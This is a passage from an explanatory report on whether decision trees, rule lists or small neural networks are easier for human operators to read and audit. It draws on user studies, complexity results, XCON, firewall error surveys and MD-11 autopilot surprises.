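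Formulas in leaves probably help with some parts of an audit and hinder others. An operator can see from the pump's formula that the pump slows as the tank fills, which would be tedious to work out from 50 leaves. But they have to subtract and multiply to predict the exact speed, instead of reading it off a leaf. If the formula has six measurements, even the pump's general behavior is hard to describe, because the effect of one measurement can cancel out the effect of another. The accuracy figures from the maze don't show how well people would cope with formulas, because no leaf there required arithmetic.

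### Tracing a path through unnamed features

A person can also trace a decision correctly without understanding anything about it. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled neural controllers for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man into decision trees and tested one tree on 50 people. A neural network condenses the last four screen images into 16 numbers, labelled F1 to F16, and the tree tests those numbers.

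One of their examples takes three steps. F13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. F7 is 0.00, which is less than 1.97, so they go left. F11 is 11.71, which is less than 20.08, so they go left again and reach action 7. The comparisons are simple, but the reader still has no idea whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing a ghost or collecting a pellet. The researchers also had a language model explain the decision in plain English, but its explanation only repeated the path, stating that the controller chose action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs.

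Participants answered four questions of this kind and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and ratings but do not state an overall accuracy, and they tested no other format for comparison. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but the test can show at most that people can compare numbers with thresholds. High trust would be worrying, because participants had no way to judge whether the decisions were sensible.

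It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000, but the printed tree starts by comparing F13 with 0.81. An earlier paper on the same game, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), has a formula that multiplies each of those three features by less than 0.0003, which would suit values in the thousands. The questions may therefore come from an older version of the tree.

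Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to a depth of three, or at most eight leaves, to make them readable, but their performance figures are for the full trees. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full tree scored almost exactly as well as the network. If a plant printed only a shortened tree for its operators, they would study a different policy from the one running the pumps.

The same researchers also produced trees for landing a simulated spacecraft, where the measurements have physical meanings such as vertical speed, angle and contact with the ground. A reader can tell from a test such as "is the vertical speed below −0.05?" that the craft is descending. The participants saw only Ms. Pac-Man, so the study could not compare their answers on both trees to show how much meaningful variables help.

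### What correct predictions show about an audit

Predicting the next action from a given state is tracing, the easiest part of an audit. Tambwekar and Gombolay gave participants the somewhat harder task of predicting the car's next few actions, which meant applying the policy, imagining how the traffic would move, and applying the policy again. An operator has to reason the same way to work out whether a pump will stop before the tank overflows.

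Small error rates add up over a run of decisions. People using the larger complete maze trees were right about 87 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, they would get ten decisions in a row right only about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25). Real errors would probably cluster, because consecutive states often lead to the same leaf, but an operator who misreads that leaf would be wrong about all of those states.

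Describing a policy seems to be harder than tracing it. Narayanan and colleagues at first asked some participants to summarise the player's strategy in one or two sentences, but dropped the question after 27 responses because even people who otherwise did well found it ill-specified. This is only weak evidence, since the wording may have been at fault, but it suggests that someone can predict individual moves without having a summary of the policy.

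Correct predictions also show little about whether someone would notice a fault. Besides the cart-pole policies, Silva and colleagues trained a tree to steer drones that track wildfires. When they read the tree, they noticed that it never sends a drone south or east. This worked because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. If the wind turned, a drone that had flown past the fire could not go back. A participant could give the right action for every state in a questionnaire and never think about the wind. The researchers understood the pattern because they had built the simulator and knew how its fires moved.

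When operators diagnose an incident, it matters whether the tree or the original network is in control. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, the car followed the tree that participants read. One of the spacecraft trees in *ReShap* agreed with its network in only 78 per cent of states. If that network were flying the craft, a person who traced the tree correctly would still predict the wrong action in the other 22 per cent.

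### Operators, deadlines and interacting controllers

The experiments had these readers and policies:

| Study | Participants | Controlled system | Formats | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | Cart-pole | Tree, rule list, simplified network | One small tree |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | 231 | Car on a highway | Tree, two kinds of text, program | One tree with 8 leaves |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 51 after the main exclusions | Player in a maze | Complete and contrastive trees | 4 to 10 leaves |
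| Qian and colleagues | 50 | Ms. Pac-Man | Tree | One tree of uncertain size |

Only Narayanan and colleagues compared policies of different sizes. They found that accuracy held up between 5 and 10 leaves, but that result can't be extended to 100 leaves, especially for tasks that involve more than one path.

None of these experiments used working operators, who know their plant and have longer to study a tree. The results may therefore underestimate how well operators would predict a controller's actions from a small tree. But a tree might also distract operators who can normally judge the plant from its gauges. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a 2024 study in which more explainable methods appeared to disrupt neurologists' own decision-making, although the neurologists were not supervising a controller.

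The researchers also did not put readers under the time pressure that operators face. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also discarded answers that took more than two minutes because they assumed the person had become distracted, although this affected only 8 of 204 pairs of answers. During an alarm, an answer that takes more than two minutes may come too late, so a test designed for operators would have to count it as a failure.

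Each experiment in the table also covered a single controller. Silva and colleagues trained trees for pairs of drones and for groups of three units in a strategy game, but showed participants only the cart-pole policies. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing several controllers, with two agents that work together to clear rubble and rescue victims after a disaster. But its participants read written explanations instead of trees, and chose an agent's next move according to the explanation.

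That is still easier than predicting how two controllers will affect each other, as an operator must with the village pump and the reservoir valve. Two trees with eight leaves each have up to 64 combinations of active leaves, and ten such trees have more than a billion. Many of those combinations could never occur in practice, but an operator can't tell which by reading the trees one at a time.

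## Is a large decision tree more transparent than a small neural network?

A large decision tree is much easier to trace by hand than a small neural network, but it can take longer to read in full. At the sizes compared here, neither is easy to describe or to check for faults just by reading it. Most of the evidence is indirect, consisting of counts of numbers and operations, computer timings, and proofs about how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Few researchers have tested people on both kinds of model, and none of them tested operators.

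### Lipton's case against large trees

Lipton's argument that a compact network might be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list was about size. The reading experiments described earlier used small trees, so they provide little evidence against it.

Lipton did not say at what size a tree becomes less transparent than a network. He thought people's ideas of a reasonable effort might differ by "only" several orders of magnitude. That is a wide range, since a tree of 10,000 nodes is three orders of magnitude larger than a tree of 10.

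His paper also describes a second kind of transparency, decomposability, which favours trees. It requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The test "is the tank less than 40 per cent full?" meets that requirement, but a network unit that adds 0.31 times the level to −1.7 times the price and 15 further terms usually doesn't. Trees with anonymous variables, such as the Ms. Pac-Man tree that tests F13, also fail. A large tree that tests meaningful measurements can therefore be opaque as a whole and still have clear parts, which a small network usually lacks.

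### Rudin's case for models that are readable by design

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of training a black box and explaining it with a second model. Her main objection is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which ones. Anyone who investigates a problem must also examine two models. Both objections apply to a distilled tree that operators read while the network runs the plant, but not to a tree that runs the plant itself.

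Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, she writes, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

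She suggests this happens because a limited amount of data usually leaves many different models about equally accurate, and a large, varied collection of models probably includes a readable one. She offers this as a hypothesis, and her examples are predictive models rather than controllers. The evidence for controllers is mixed, since small trees match neural networks on some tasks and fall well short on others.

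None of this is a defence of large trees. Rudin applies the term "black box" to any function that is too complicated for a human to comprehend, which could include a tree with thousands of leaves. She criticises standard fitting algorithms, including the CART algorithm that VIPER uses, because they might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. She would instead choose the model that minimises

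share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

where size can be the number of leaves and λ is the amount of error the designer will accept to remove one leaf. If λ is 0.01, each extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error. Errors can't exceed 100 per cent, so no tree with more than about 100 leaves could be the best choice. A tree with 1,024 leaves could win only if λ were below about 0.001.

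Lipton and Rudin therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither treats a model as readable just because it is a tree. But Rudin sees a use for some large models. A bank might refuse a loan if any of several hundred rules applies, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The whole model could fill several pages, but the customer only needs to see one rule that applied to them.

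This works because the bank has to justify refusals but not approvals. An operator may need to explain whichever action a controller takes. Suppose 200 rules can each start a pump, which otherwise stays off. One matching rule explains why the pump is running, but to explain why it is off, the operator has to confirm that none of the 200 applied. A tree avoids this because every action has its own path. Rudin also mentions falling rule lists, which put the most serious cases first, so a doctor needs only a few conditions to identify a high-risk patient. A controller that handled emergencies in its first few rules would give operators its shortest explanations during emergencies, when they have little time to read them.

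### Seventeen measurements and six actions

A controller that receives 17 measurements and chooses one of six actions could be a balanced decision tree of depth 10, with 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, or a neural network with two hidden layers of 8 units each. In the network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the six output units then computes a weighted sum, and the controller takes the action with the largest result.

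The network has 17 × 8 + 8 × 8 + 8 × 6 = 248 weights. Each of its 22 units also has a constant, which makes 270 parameters. Computing one decision takes one multiplication per weight.

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 1,023 thresholds | 270 weights and constants |
| Other items to read | 1,023 variable names and 1,024 actions | None |
| Work for one decision | 10 comparisons | 248 multiplications, 248 additions and 21 comparisons |
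| Separate cases | 1,024 leaves | Up to 65,536 on-off patterns |
| Length at 16 bits per number | 26,602 bits | 4,320 bits |

At five seconds per step, a person would need 50 seconds to trace a decision through the tree and more than 20 minutes to do the network's multiplications alone. Under Slack and colleagues' counting method, the tree needs 32 operations and the network needs over 500, about five times the level at which they thought people might begin to struggle.

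The network is much shorter to write down. The bit lengths in the table use the same kind of code as the earlier example of a rule list and a tree, which takes 5 bits to name one of 17 variables and 3 bits to name one of six actions. In this code, a tree with 167 leaves is as long as the network, and any larger tree is longer. The video-quality tree described earlier has 200 leaves, so trees that researchers offer for inspection can exceed this size.

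However, a model with few numbers can still have many cases. Each hidden unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, so the 16 units allow up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on/off patterns. Some of these can't occur. For example, if the whole first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros and always has the same pattern. Within any one pattern, the network reduces to six weighted sums of the 17 measurements, or 108 numbers including constants, while a leaf of the tree contains a single action. A case-by-case list of the network's behaviour could therefore be far longer than the tree.

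These figures compare size without matching the two policies for performance. The half-cheetah robot also has 17 measurements and six outputs, although its outputs are continuous forces rather than alternatives to choose from. The trees described earlier for this robot ranged from at most 64 nodes to 9,757. Whether a tree for this kind of task is longer than a small network depends heavily on which tests the tree may use.

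### Forty thousand policies written as plain code

Kohler and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by distilling neural controllers into roughly 40,000 smaller policies: 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The 15 types and sizes of policy were axis-parallel and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, networks from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16, and linear policies, which compute one weighted sum per action. The researchers compared the policies on the two measures described earlier, computation time and size in bytes.

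Before the final measurements, the researchers rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that shows each operation and performs them one at a time. A policy normally runs through a software library, where a single command hides the arithmetic. The library may also carry out many of a network's multiplications at once, which a person can't do. When rewritten, a linear policy for mountain car becomes three formulas, the first of which is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, followed by comparisons to find the largest result.

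Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores however many parameters they had, which contradicts user studies in which people found large trees harder than small ones. With it, trees were faster than networks, but networks could take up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues interpret these results as supporting both sides of the argument, since trees need less work for one decision and a network can be smaller overall.

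Neither trees nor networks were best on every task. A network offered the best balance between reward and either measure of simplicity on a task that involves landing a spacecraft safely, while a tree did so on Pong. Of the task features the researchers examined, the number of measurements best predicted how simple a task's good policies are, with 81 per cent of the predictive importance for computing time and 36 per cent for size. None of their small policies solved the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 measurements.

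Both measures only approximate human effort. A processor multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, so computing time, like a count of operations, probably understates how much easier a tree is for a person to trace. The largest trees were also much smaller than the infrastructure trees with hundreds or thousands of leaves, where the network's advantage in length would matter most.

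### When a path contains tests that the decision did not need

A path through a tree looks like a list of reasons for the action, but some of its tests may have made no difference. Suppose an engineer fixes the village pump's overflow with a new tree:

- Test 1: does electricity cost less than 10 cents? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
- Test 2: is the tank less than 90 per cent full? If yes, run the pump. If no, stop it.
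- Test 3: is the tank less than 40 per cent full? If yes, run the pump. If no, stop it.

When the tank is 30 per cent full and power costs 6 cents, the path is "power is cheap, the level is below 90, so run". An operator who reads this may conclude that the pump is running because power is cheap, and expect it to stop when the price rises. But at 30 per cent the pump runs at any price. A set of measurements that determines the action whatever the others are is called a sufficient reason, and here the level alone is one. At 60 per cent, the path is the same but the price does matter.

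*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) analyses this problem in theory and practice, and gives methods for computing shorter explanations from a path. In the basic check of whether the level is enough, a program keeps the level at 30 and lets the price vary. It follows the one correct branch at every test of the level and both branches at every test of the price. If all the leaves it reaches hold the same action, the price was irrelevant.

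A person can work out which tests mattered to a decision when there are only three. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader who can trace a decision in ten comparisons may be unable to say which of the ten mattered, because checking what happens without one variable may mean following hundreds of branches. The top test is especially likely to mislead readers because it appears on every path, including those where it has no effect.

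### Questions that a computer can answer

Some researchers compare models by how quickly the work of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. A question is easy if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. For the hard questions below, the work grows much faster in the worst case with every known method, and most computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

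Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this idea to trees, neural networks and single weighted sums with a threshold, which are the same as one oblique test. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. They considered four questions about individual decisions:

| Question | Tree | One weighted sum | Neural network |
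|---|---|---|---|
| Do these measurements alone fix the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest number of measurements that would have to change to alter the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| With these measurements fixed, how many states lead to this action? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of measurements that fixes the action? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |

The first three questions are easy to answer for a tree because a program can work upwards from the leaves. To count states, it counts how many lead to "run" below each test by combining the counts from the two branches. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because the number of possible sets of measurements doubles with each extra measurement. All four questions are still easier to answer for trees than for networks, and Barceló and colleagues take this as support for the common belief that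 trees are more interpretable. They do not claim that their definition is the right one, since most definitions of interpretability refer to people.

Other researchers found the same advantage when they asked how much an input could change without altering the outcome, as in "the pump would have stopped even if power had been cheap" (*Even-if Explanations*, 2024). The answer is easier to compute for trees and single weighted sums than for networks with hidden layers.

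These results are weaker evidence for comparing a large tree with a small network than they look, because they describe how work grows with a model's own size, and a tree may need to be far larger than a network to represent the same policy. Suppose a pump stops when at least 9 of 17 on-off sensors report a fault. One weighted sum can represent this with 17 weights of 1 and a threshold of 9. A tree needs at least 48,620 leaves. There are 24,310 ways for exactly 9 sensors to report a fault, and in each of them the action would change if any one of those 9 stopped reporting it. The tree therefore has to test all 9, and each combination needs its own leaf. The same reasoning gives another 24,310 leaves for the cases with exactly 8 faults. Answering a question about such a tree can take little work relative to the tree's size and still take more work than answering it about the weighted sum.

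Barceló and colleagues' results for trees also cover diagrams whose branches can rejoin. Such a diagram needs only 81 tests for this pump, because it records how many of the sensors tested so far have reported a fault and how many have not, regardless of which ones they were.

The proofs also concern the worst case as models grow. A computer could examine all 65,536 patterns in a network with 16 hidden units, and a controller with 17 on-off inputs has only 131,072 possible states, so "hard" questions about models this small may take a computer very little time. The results are more relevant to the large networks that engineers usually train. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under a further assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

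An operator may also want to know something about the whole policy, such as which sensors can ever affect the pump. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the analysis to such questions. For a tree, it is easy to find the smallest set of measurements that fixes the action in every state, but hard to find the smallest set for one state. Both problems are hard for networks, though the one about every state is still the easier of the two. For a single weighted sum, the problem about one state is easy and the one about every state is hard.

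One decision can have a huge number of equally good explanations. If all 17 sensors in the example report a fault, any 9 of them are enough to stop the pump, which gives 24,310 shortest explanations. For the policy as a whole, Bassan and colleagues proved that only one set of measurements is enough to determine every action and has nothing that can be removed. A program can therefore find this set by dropping unneeded measurements one at a time, in any order. To check whether a set is enough, the program looks for two leaves with different actions that the controller could reach without any measurement in the set changing. If it finds such a pair, the set is not enough.

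A tree with 1,024 leaves has 523,776 pairs of leaves to check, which a computer can do quickly but a person cannot. The result is a list of the measurements that can affect the policy's output. This could help an operator, who would learn, for example, that a failed sensor can never affect the pump, but it doesn't describe how the policy uses the measurements on the list.

Some useful questions are easy to answer for any type of model, whether a tree or a network. For example, an operator's software can rerun the controller with one on-off sensor's reading reversed to check whether that sensor alone changed the current action.

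### Did people do better with readable models?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, ran two online studies with 168 participants each to test whether people understand readable models better than black boxes. Education workers used models that predict whether a student will fail, and real estate workers used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. The black box in both studies was a random forest, not a neural network.

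Each participant used one black box and one readable model. The black box came alone or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The readable model was a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. With every model, participants also saw a summary of which inputs mattered most overall. They then predicted the model's output for one case and named the most important input.

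On average, people did no better with the readable models on either task. They were best at predicting the output of a black box, without SHAP in the education study and with SHAP in the housing study. They also rated the readable models as more confusing. When asked to name the most important input, they did worst with the decision tree. They often chose the variable in the top test whether or not it was the most important, a mistake that redundant tests also encourage.

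The result is a reason not to assume that a tree diagram helps. Bell and colleagues suggest that the additional information confused people, while those with a plain black box had less to read. But each participant predicted only one output per model, and someone can predict that a student with many past failures will fail again without understanding the model. The question about the most important input was also unclear, because participants saw a particular case but had to answer for the model as a whole, and Bell and colleagues think this made the scores too low.

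Participants knew their field, so they were more like operators than most crowd workers are. But they spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey, and the models made predictions instead of controlling anything. Each study also included only one decision tree, so it can't show how the comparison changes as trees grow.

### The answer for each part of an audit

The tree's clearest advantage is that its decisions are easier to trace. An operator can work through ten comparisons during an alarm, but not 248 multiplications. In the cart-pole study by Silva and colleagues, participants were slower with even a simplified network than with a tree. In practice a computer can work out the action for either model, so the tree's main benefit is that the operator can check each step against a gauge.

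To describe the whole policy, an operator would have to understand either 1,024 leaves or the combined effect of 270 numbers. The network is shorter, but its numbers mean little individually, whereas the operator can describe the tree one branch at a time. For example, if every leaf on the branch for tanks less than 20 per cent full runs the pump, one sentence describes that branch. This helps only if the leaves on a branch follow such a simple pattern and the tree tests measurements the operator knows. No experiment has compared descriptions of a large tree with descriptions of a small network, so the tree's advantage is plausible but unproven.

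Finding a fault by reading is also more feasible with the tree, though still inconvenient. Checking all 1,024 paths for a missing upper limit on the level, as in the village pump, would take about five hours if each path took 17.8 seconds, the time people needed to classify an animal. An engineer might do this once before the controller goes into service. The network has no comparable list of paths, so the engineer would need software to check it, and software can also check the tree.

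During an incident, the operator usually knows the current readings and needs to find out which of them led to the action. If the tree controls the system, rather than copying a network that does, the operator has to check at most ten tests, some of which may be redundant. The network uses all 17 readings in its calculation, and the operator needs software to find out which ones mattered. Even with the tree, working backward from the action alone is much harder, because 1,024 leaves and six actions give an average of about 170 possible paths per action.

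## Does being able to read a rule set help people find its faults?

Reading a model can help someone who is looking for its faults, but showing its workings to people who are busy using it can make them miss its mistakes. The main experiments tested crowd workers with a very simple model. The evidence on long rule sets comes from computer configuration, firewalls and airliner autopilots, where professionals worked with hundreds or thousands of rules. These cases are closer to an operator's job than the experiments are, but most of the evidence is from surveys and records, not controlled tests.

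### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. For all but one apartment, the prediction was the same in every group, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

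In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had one bedroom but two and three bathrooms, respectively. The model doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced both too high.

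As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this last comparison only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests, but the same pattern appeared in the second experiment. Eight weights are far fewer than the hundreds of numbers in many of the controllers described earlier.

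Seeing the weights did not help people notice the model's mistakes. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not. This happened again in the second experiment, which used lower prices in case New York's had confused people. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, but those who saw the weights made worse estimates of the actual sale price. People with any version of the model also did worse on that apartment than people with no model.

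The researchers suggest two reasons. One is information overload, in which people reading the weights pay less attention to the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen or given to pull their next estimate towards it. People who understood the two-variable model correctly guessed it would give a high price, and that guess may have raised their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a more sensible starting point.

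In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. The fourth experiment stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction, to remove that source of anchoring. For the unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a warning about the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse if they got no warning. The warning moved people further from the inflated price, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This fits the overload explanation, although a warning that names the problem would probably help whatever the cause.

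Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest having software flag unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. In the village pump's control room, a message that power has been cheap for 40 hours might then be more useful than a permanent display of the tree. The researchers did not test these suggestions on professionals, and their experiments included no trees or rule lists.

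The researchers did, however, find the model's weakness by reading its weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to choose the unusual apartments, and note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same weights helped researchers who were looking for a fault but not crowd workers who were trying to price an apartment. The researchers had more expertise, more time and a different purpose, and the experiments can't show which of these mattered. This suggests that operators may benefit more from reading a policy before a shift than from having it on the screen during one.

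### Thousands of rules for configuring computers

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, used a program called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete computer specifications. XCON consisted of if-then rules, about 750 of them when DEC received the first version in 1980. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987), it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of the rules changed every year, which at that size is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day.

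According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate. If that rate held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes.

Soloway reports that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it to make maintenance easier. Soloway assessed the new version's potential while DEC was still writing it, so the paper is not evidence that the restructuring worked in practice.

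One likely cause of the trouble is how XCON's rules interacted. The program assembled each specification step by step in a shared memory, and each rule applied when the contents of that memory met its conditions. Suppose one rule adds a second power supply when a cabinet holds more than six circuit boards, and another adds a cooling board when there are two power supplies. An engineer who lowers the limit from six boards to five also changes which orders get a cooling board, even though the edited rule doesn't mention cooling.

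XCON's maintainers worked directly with its rules for years, so they were more like the engineers who build a controller than the operators who supervise it. Their experience suggests that a rule set can perform well and have readable rules, yet still be very hard to change safely. However, struggling to change rules is not the same as failing to find their faults, and any program would be hard to maintain if half of it changed every year.

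### Errors in corporate firewalls

A firewall is a simple controller that determines which traffic may pass between a company's network and the outside world. Administrators write and maintain its policy by hand, typically as a rule list.

Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, examined 84 rule sets that companies provided between 2003 and 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. The Check Point firewalls had 2 to 617 rules, with a median of 79. In a 2004 study of 37 Check Point rule sets, Wool had found that the more complex ones contained more errors.

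Both studies needed a measure of complexity. In 2004, Wool added the number of rules, the number of objects (named computers, networks or groups of these) and the number of pairs of network connections. He later decided that this gave too little weight to connections, because a firewall with 12 of them scored only 63 points more than an otherwise identical one with 3. The new measure for Check Point firewalls is:

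complexity = rules × connections + objects

A firewall with the median number of rules (79), connections (4) and objects (572) scores 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. Cisco firewalls are set up differently, so Wool scored them by counting the lines in the configuration file and subtracting 50, roughly the number of standard lines in every file.

Wool then searched for 36 types of error, all of them clear violations of accepted security practice. More than 60 per cent of the firewalls had a rule that allowed any kind of traffic to go to any destination. In 42 per cent, outsiders could reach Microsoft file-sharing services that computer worms often attacked. The number of error types rose with complexity roughly as follows:

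errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

This gives 6 types of error at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Wool concludes that administrators can't manage complex rule sets effectively. He recommends adding a separate small firewall for a new part of the network instead of extending the main one.

The correlation would appear even if administrators checked every rule equally well, because a longer rule set has more chances to contain each type of error. Wool also counted each type only once, however many rules had that error, so his figures don't show whether rules in large sets were more likely to be wrong. The sample may also be biased, because the companies were buying software to audit their firewalls, and some reportedly already found their rule sets too complex to manage.

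Many of the errors Wool found were each caused by a single rule that allowed far too much, which a trained reader should recognise immediately. These rules stayed in place even though the administrators could read them at any time. Wool doesn't report whether anyone had checked them, so the study shows that faults can persist in a readable policy, but not how many a careful reader would have found.

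At least one type of firewall error usually involves several rules. An administrator writes a rule that allows a very wide range of traffic, then places a few rules above it to block particular services. Each blocking rule looks sensible, but together the rules still let almost everything through. Someone who read only the blocking rules would think the firewall was stricter than it is.

Cisco firewalls had a median of 6 errors, compared with 14 for Check Point. At similar complexity, Cisco firewalls had about five fewer errors. Wool thinks Cisco's more difficult configuration language encouraged administrators to keep their rule sets small. If so, a format that is easier to write may leave people with more rules to audit. But the largest Cisco firewalls, of which there were only five, had about as many errors as the worst Check Point ones.

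### Autopilot rules that surprised pilots

Airline pilots are operators in the sense used here. On the MD-11 airliner, vertical guidance software chose the aircraft's target altitude and speed and how to reach them. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) reports that this software contained 289 rules. The cockpit displays did not show where a target came from, so pilots had to work it out from several instruments.

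Feary and colleagues sent a questionnaire to Federal Express pilots who flew the MD-11, and 203 (37 per cent) replied. The table shows how many had experienced each kind of surprise at least occasionally.

| Surprise | Pilots |
|---|---|
| The aircraft slowed down too early | 64% |
| Unexplained altitude errors | 58% |
| Unpredictable speed targets | 47% |
| Failure to meet an altitude restriction | 43% |
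| Unexplained error messages | 39% |

Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Still, the figures are consistent with earlier surveys that the researchers cite, in which 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots and 67 per cent of Airbus A320 pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. In a typical automation surprise, the software works as its designers intended but the pilot expects something else.

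Many of the rules cover situations that rarely arise. In *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (2001), Sherry, Feary and colleagues explain that typical VNAV software chooses from 16 altitude targets and 26 speed targets. Pilots generally know only the few that are common and self-explanatory. Airlines add to the problem by training pilots only in the basic features and leaving them to learn the rest from each other.

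The controls and displays also hide differences between rules. During a descent, the same button can start any of six behaviours, depending on the aircraft's position, and the software later switches between them by itself. One display message can stand for any of four behaviours. Suppose air traffic control asks for a faster descent, and the pilot extends the airbrakes. If the software is keeping the aircraft on a calculated path, the aircraft descends no faster. A pilot who thinks a different behaviour is active will be puzzled, even though the software is following its rules.

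*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a similar problem with a wheel that sets how fast the aircraft climbs or descends. Normally the aircraft flies to its assigned altitude at the chosen rate and levels off. But if the pilot turns the wheel after the aircraft has begun to level off, it flies past the assigned altitude. The display shows the same message in both cases.

Their training program included a table of the autopilot's rules, with the conditions that currently applied highlighted. Experts found the table useful for exploring how the autopilot behaved, but novices did not use it. This is only a brief observation, but it fits the contrast between the researchers and the crowd workers in the apartment experiments. A complete rule set may mainly help people who already know what to look for.

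The pilots had never seen the rules, so their surprises are not evidence that reading rules doesn't help. They do show that writing a controller as rules does not by itself make it predictable to the people who supervise it. In a simulator experiment by Feary and colleagues, airline pilots performed better after training in the guidance logic, and better still when they also had a new display that described what the aircraft was doing. This is unusually direct evidence that operators benefit from understanding a controller's logic. However, these pilots took a course that the researchers had prepared from the logic, which is much easier than reading 289 rules unaided.

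### How clear rules combine into faults

These cases suggest a common mechanism. Each rule is clear by itself, but some faults appear only when rules overlap, when they are in the wrong order, or when one rule changes the conditions for another. Two rules for the village pump are enough to show this:

- Rule A: if the tank is more than 95 per cent full, stop the pump.
- Rule B: if power costs less than 10 cents, run the pump.

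Rule A stops a pump when its tank is nearly full, and rule B runs the pump when power is cheap. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict when the tank is 97 per cent full and power costs 6 cents. The pump stops if A comes first in the rule list, but keeps running and overflows the tank if B comes first. Someone who checks each rule separately will approve both lists because they contain the same rules, so they have to compare A with B to find the fault.

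The number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of rules. Each of n rules can be paired with n − 1 others, and counting each pair only once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for a set of 100 rules. The table shows how long it would take to check every pair at one minute each, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year.

| Rule set | Rules | Pairs | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
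| Largest in the experiments by Lage and colleagues | 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| Median Check Point firewall | 79 | 3,081 | 6 days |
| Example with 100 rules | 100 | 4,950 | 10 days |
| MD-11 vertical guidance | 289 | 41,616 | 87 days |
| Largest Check Point firewall | 617 | 190,036 | 396 days |
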